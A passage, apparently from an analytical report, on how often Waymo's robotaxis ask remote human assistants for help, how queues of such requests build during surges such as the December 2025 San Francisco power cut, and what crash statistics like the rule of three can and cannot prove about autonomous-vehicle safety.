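None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles need help. Waymo argued that the number is a poor measure of performance, partly because vehicles resolve most of their requests before anyone responds. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles a week. The 70 include a team that handles collisions and talks to the police. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the assistants as overseeing the robotaxis, but Waymo says that they take requests from a common pool and do not monitor particular vehicles.

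That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles, although some of the fleet will be parked or charging. To see what it implies, suppose all 3,000 vehicles are on the road. The average number of busy staff is

vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × seconds per request / 3,600.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Staff busy at 10 seconds each | Staff busy at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25 |
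| 3 | 25 | 75 |
| 6 | 50 | 150 |

The request rates and durations in this table are assumptions. Seventy assistants could be ample or far too few, depending on the actual figures, which Waymo keeps confidential.

Waymo's figures can be used to estimate an upper limit on how often its staff help. Its cars drive four million miles a week, or about 23,800 an hour. If all 70 assistants worked without a break on 30-second requests, they could answer 8,400 an hour, or one every 2.8 miles. The cars make 400,000 trips a week and average 10 miles per trip, including miles without passengers, so staff could answer at most three or four requests per trip. The real number could be much lower, since a company would not normally keep all its staff busy all the time.

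Averages also don't show how quickly a backlog can build during a surge. If requests jumped from one to six per vehicle per hour, 18,000 would arrive every hour. At 30 seconds per request, 70 people can answer 8,400 an hour, so the backlog would grow by 160 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,600 vehicles would be waiting, and a new request would take more than 11 minutes to reach the front of the queue.

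On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came at once that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company said its cars would send fewer requests in future.

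Each request may well have been sensible. A car that is uncertain at a dark junction should request help, and stopping is a reasonable fallback if nobody answers. But the power cut made hundreds of cars uncertain at once. As an invented example, if 800 cars each reached a dark signal every two minutes and requested 30 seconds of help each time, answering them would occupy 200 people. Methods such as ThriftyDAgger limit a learner's requests to a budget, but treat each learner separately. A fleet needs a shared budget and a way to use one answer for many cars, since "treat dark signals as four-way stops" would have been the right advice at most of those junctions.

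Power cuts are a form of distribution shift that a scene benchmark would probably miss, because a car tested alone at one dark traffic light could handle it perfectly by requesting help.

When Senator Markey's report appeared in March 2026, no federal standard covered remote assistance, so companies set their own limits on delay, staffing and working hours. Zoox says it follows a California regulation on training remote staff and the conditions of a federal exemption for its vehicles, which include training and reporting. An industry consortium has published a voluntary best practice, and Waymo had an outside auditor check its operation against it in 2025. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced plans for a law on where remote staff work, their qualifications, network delay and reporting. The reporting requirement would be the most useful for research, particularly if companies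 had to report their longest waits as well as the average.

### What crash records can prove

Crash rates avoid many of these problems, because they count what happened to people however often the vehicle asked for help. The difficulty is that serious crashes are rare. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death and its true rate is p deaths per mile. The chance of such a clean record is about

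e^(−pn).

If incidents occur independently at a rate of p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn = 3. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the upper limit on the true rate at 95 percent confidence, a method called the *rule of three*. Nuro reports 1.7 million automated miles without an at-fault incident. By this rule, its true rate could still be as high as one such incident every 570,000 miles.

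Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in their 2016 study *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would need

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that its rate was no higher. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, that would take about 12 and a half years. Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, could do it in 69 weeks.

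Mileage is thus a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2016, but a single death, even one caused by another driver, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Passing the test shows only that the fleet is probably no worse than the average driver. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or more than 40 years at Waymo's current pace. The software would change many times in that period, so the result would be an average over policies that were mostly no longer in use.

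Researchers therefore turn to injuries, which are more common. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists. Waymo's own newer figure, in its letter to Markey, is 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles. The company calls this a tenfold increase in safety, but that applies only to serious-injury crashes.

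Differences this large are hard to dismiss, but the comparison has weaknesses. Kusano and most of the team worked for Waymo. The company has to report even minor crashes, while many human drivers never report theirs, so the researchers had to adjust the human figures. They also had to match the streets where the cars drove, and no adjustment can make the two groups identical in weather, time of day and vehicle age. There were so few serious injuries that the 85 percent figure has a wide margin of error. Even zero deaths in 56.7 million miles would only rule out death rates above 5.3 per 100 million miles, almost five times the human average.

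Waymo's crash rates also reflect more than its policy, including the sensors, the maps, the choice of streets, the remote staff and the condition of the tyres. They do not isolate the effect of human-guided training, since no company has published crash rates for two fleets that differ only in whether the policy was trained on human corrections. The crash record would be the same whether Waymo's cars avoid pedestrians because test drivers once corrected them or because their sensors detect objects further away in the dark than a person can.
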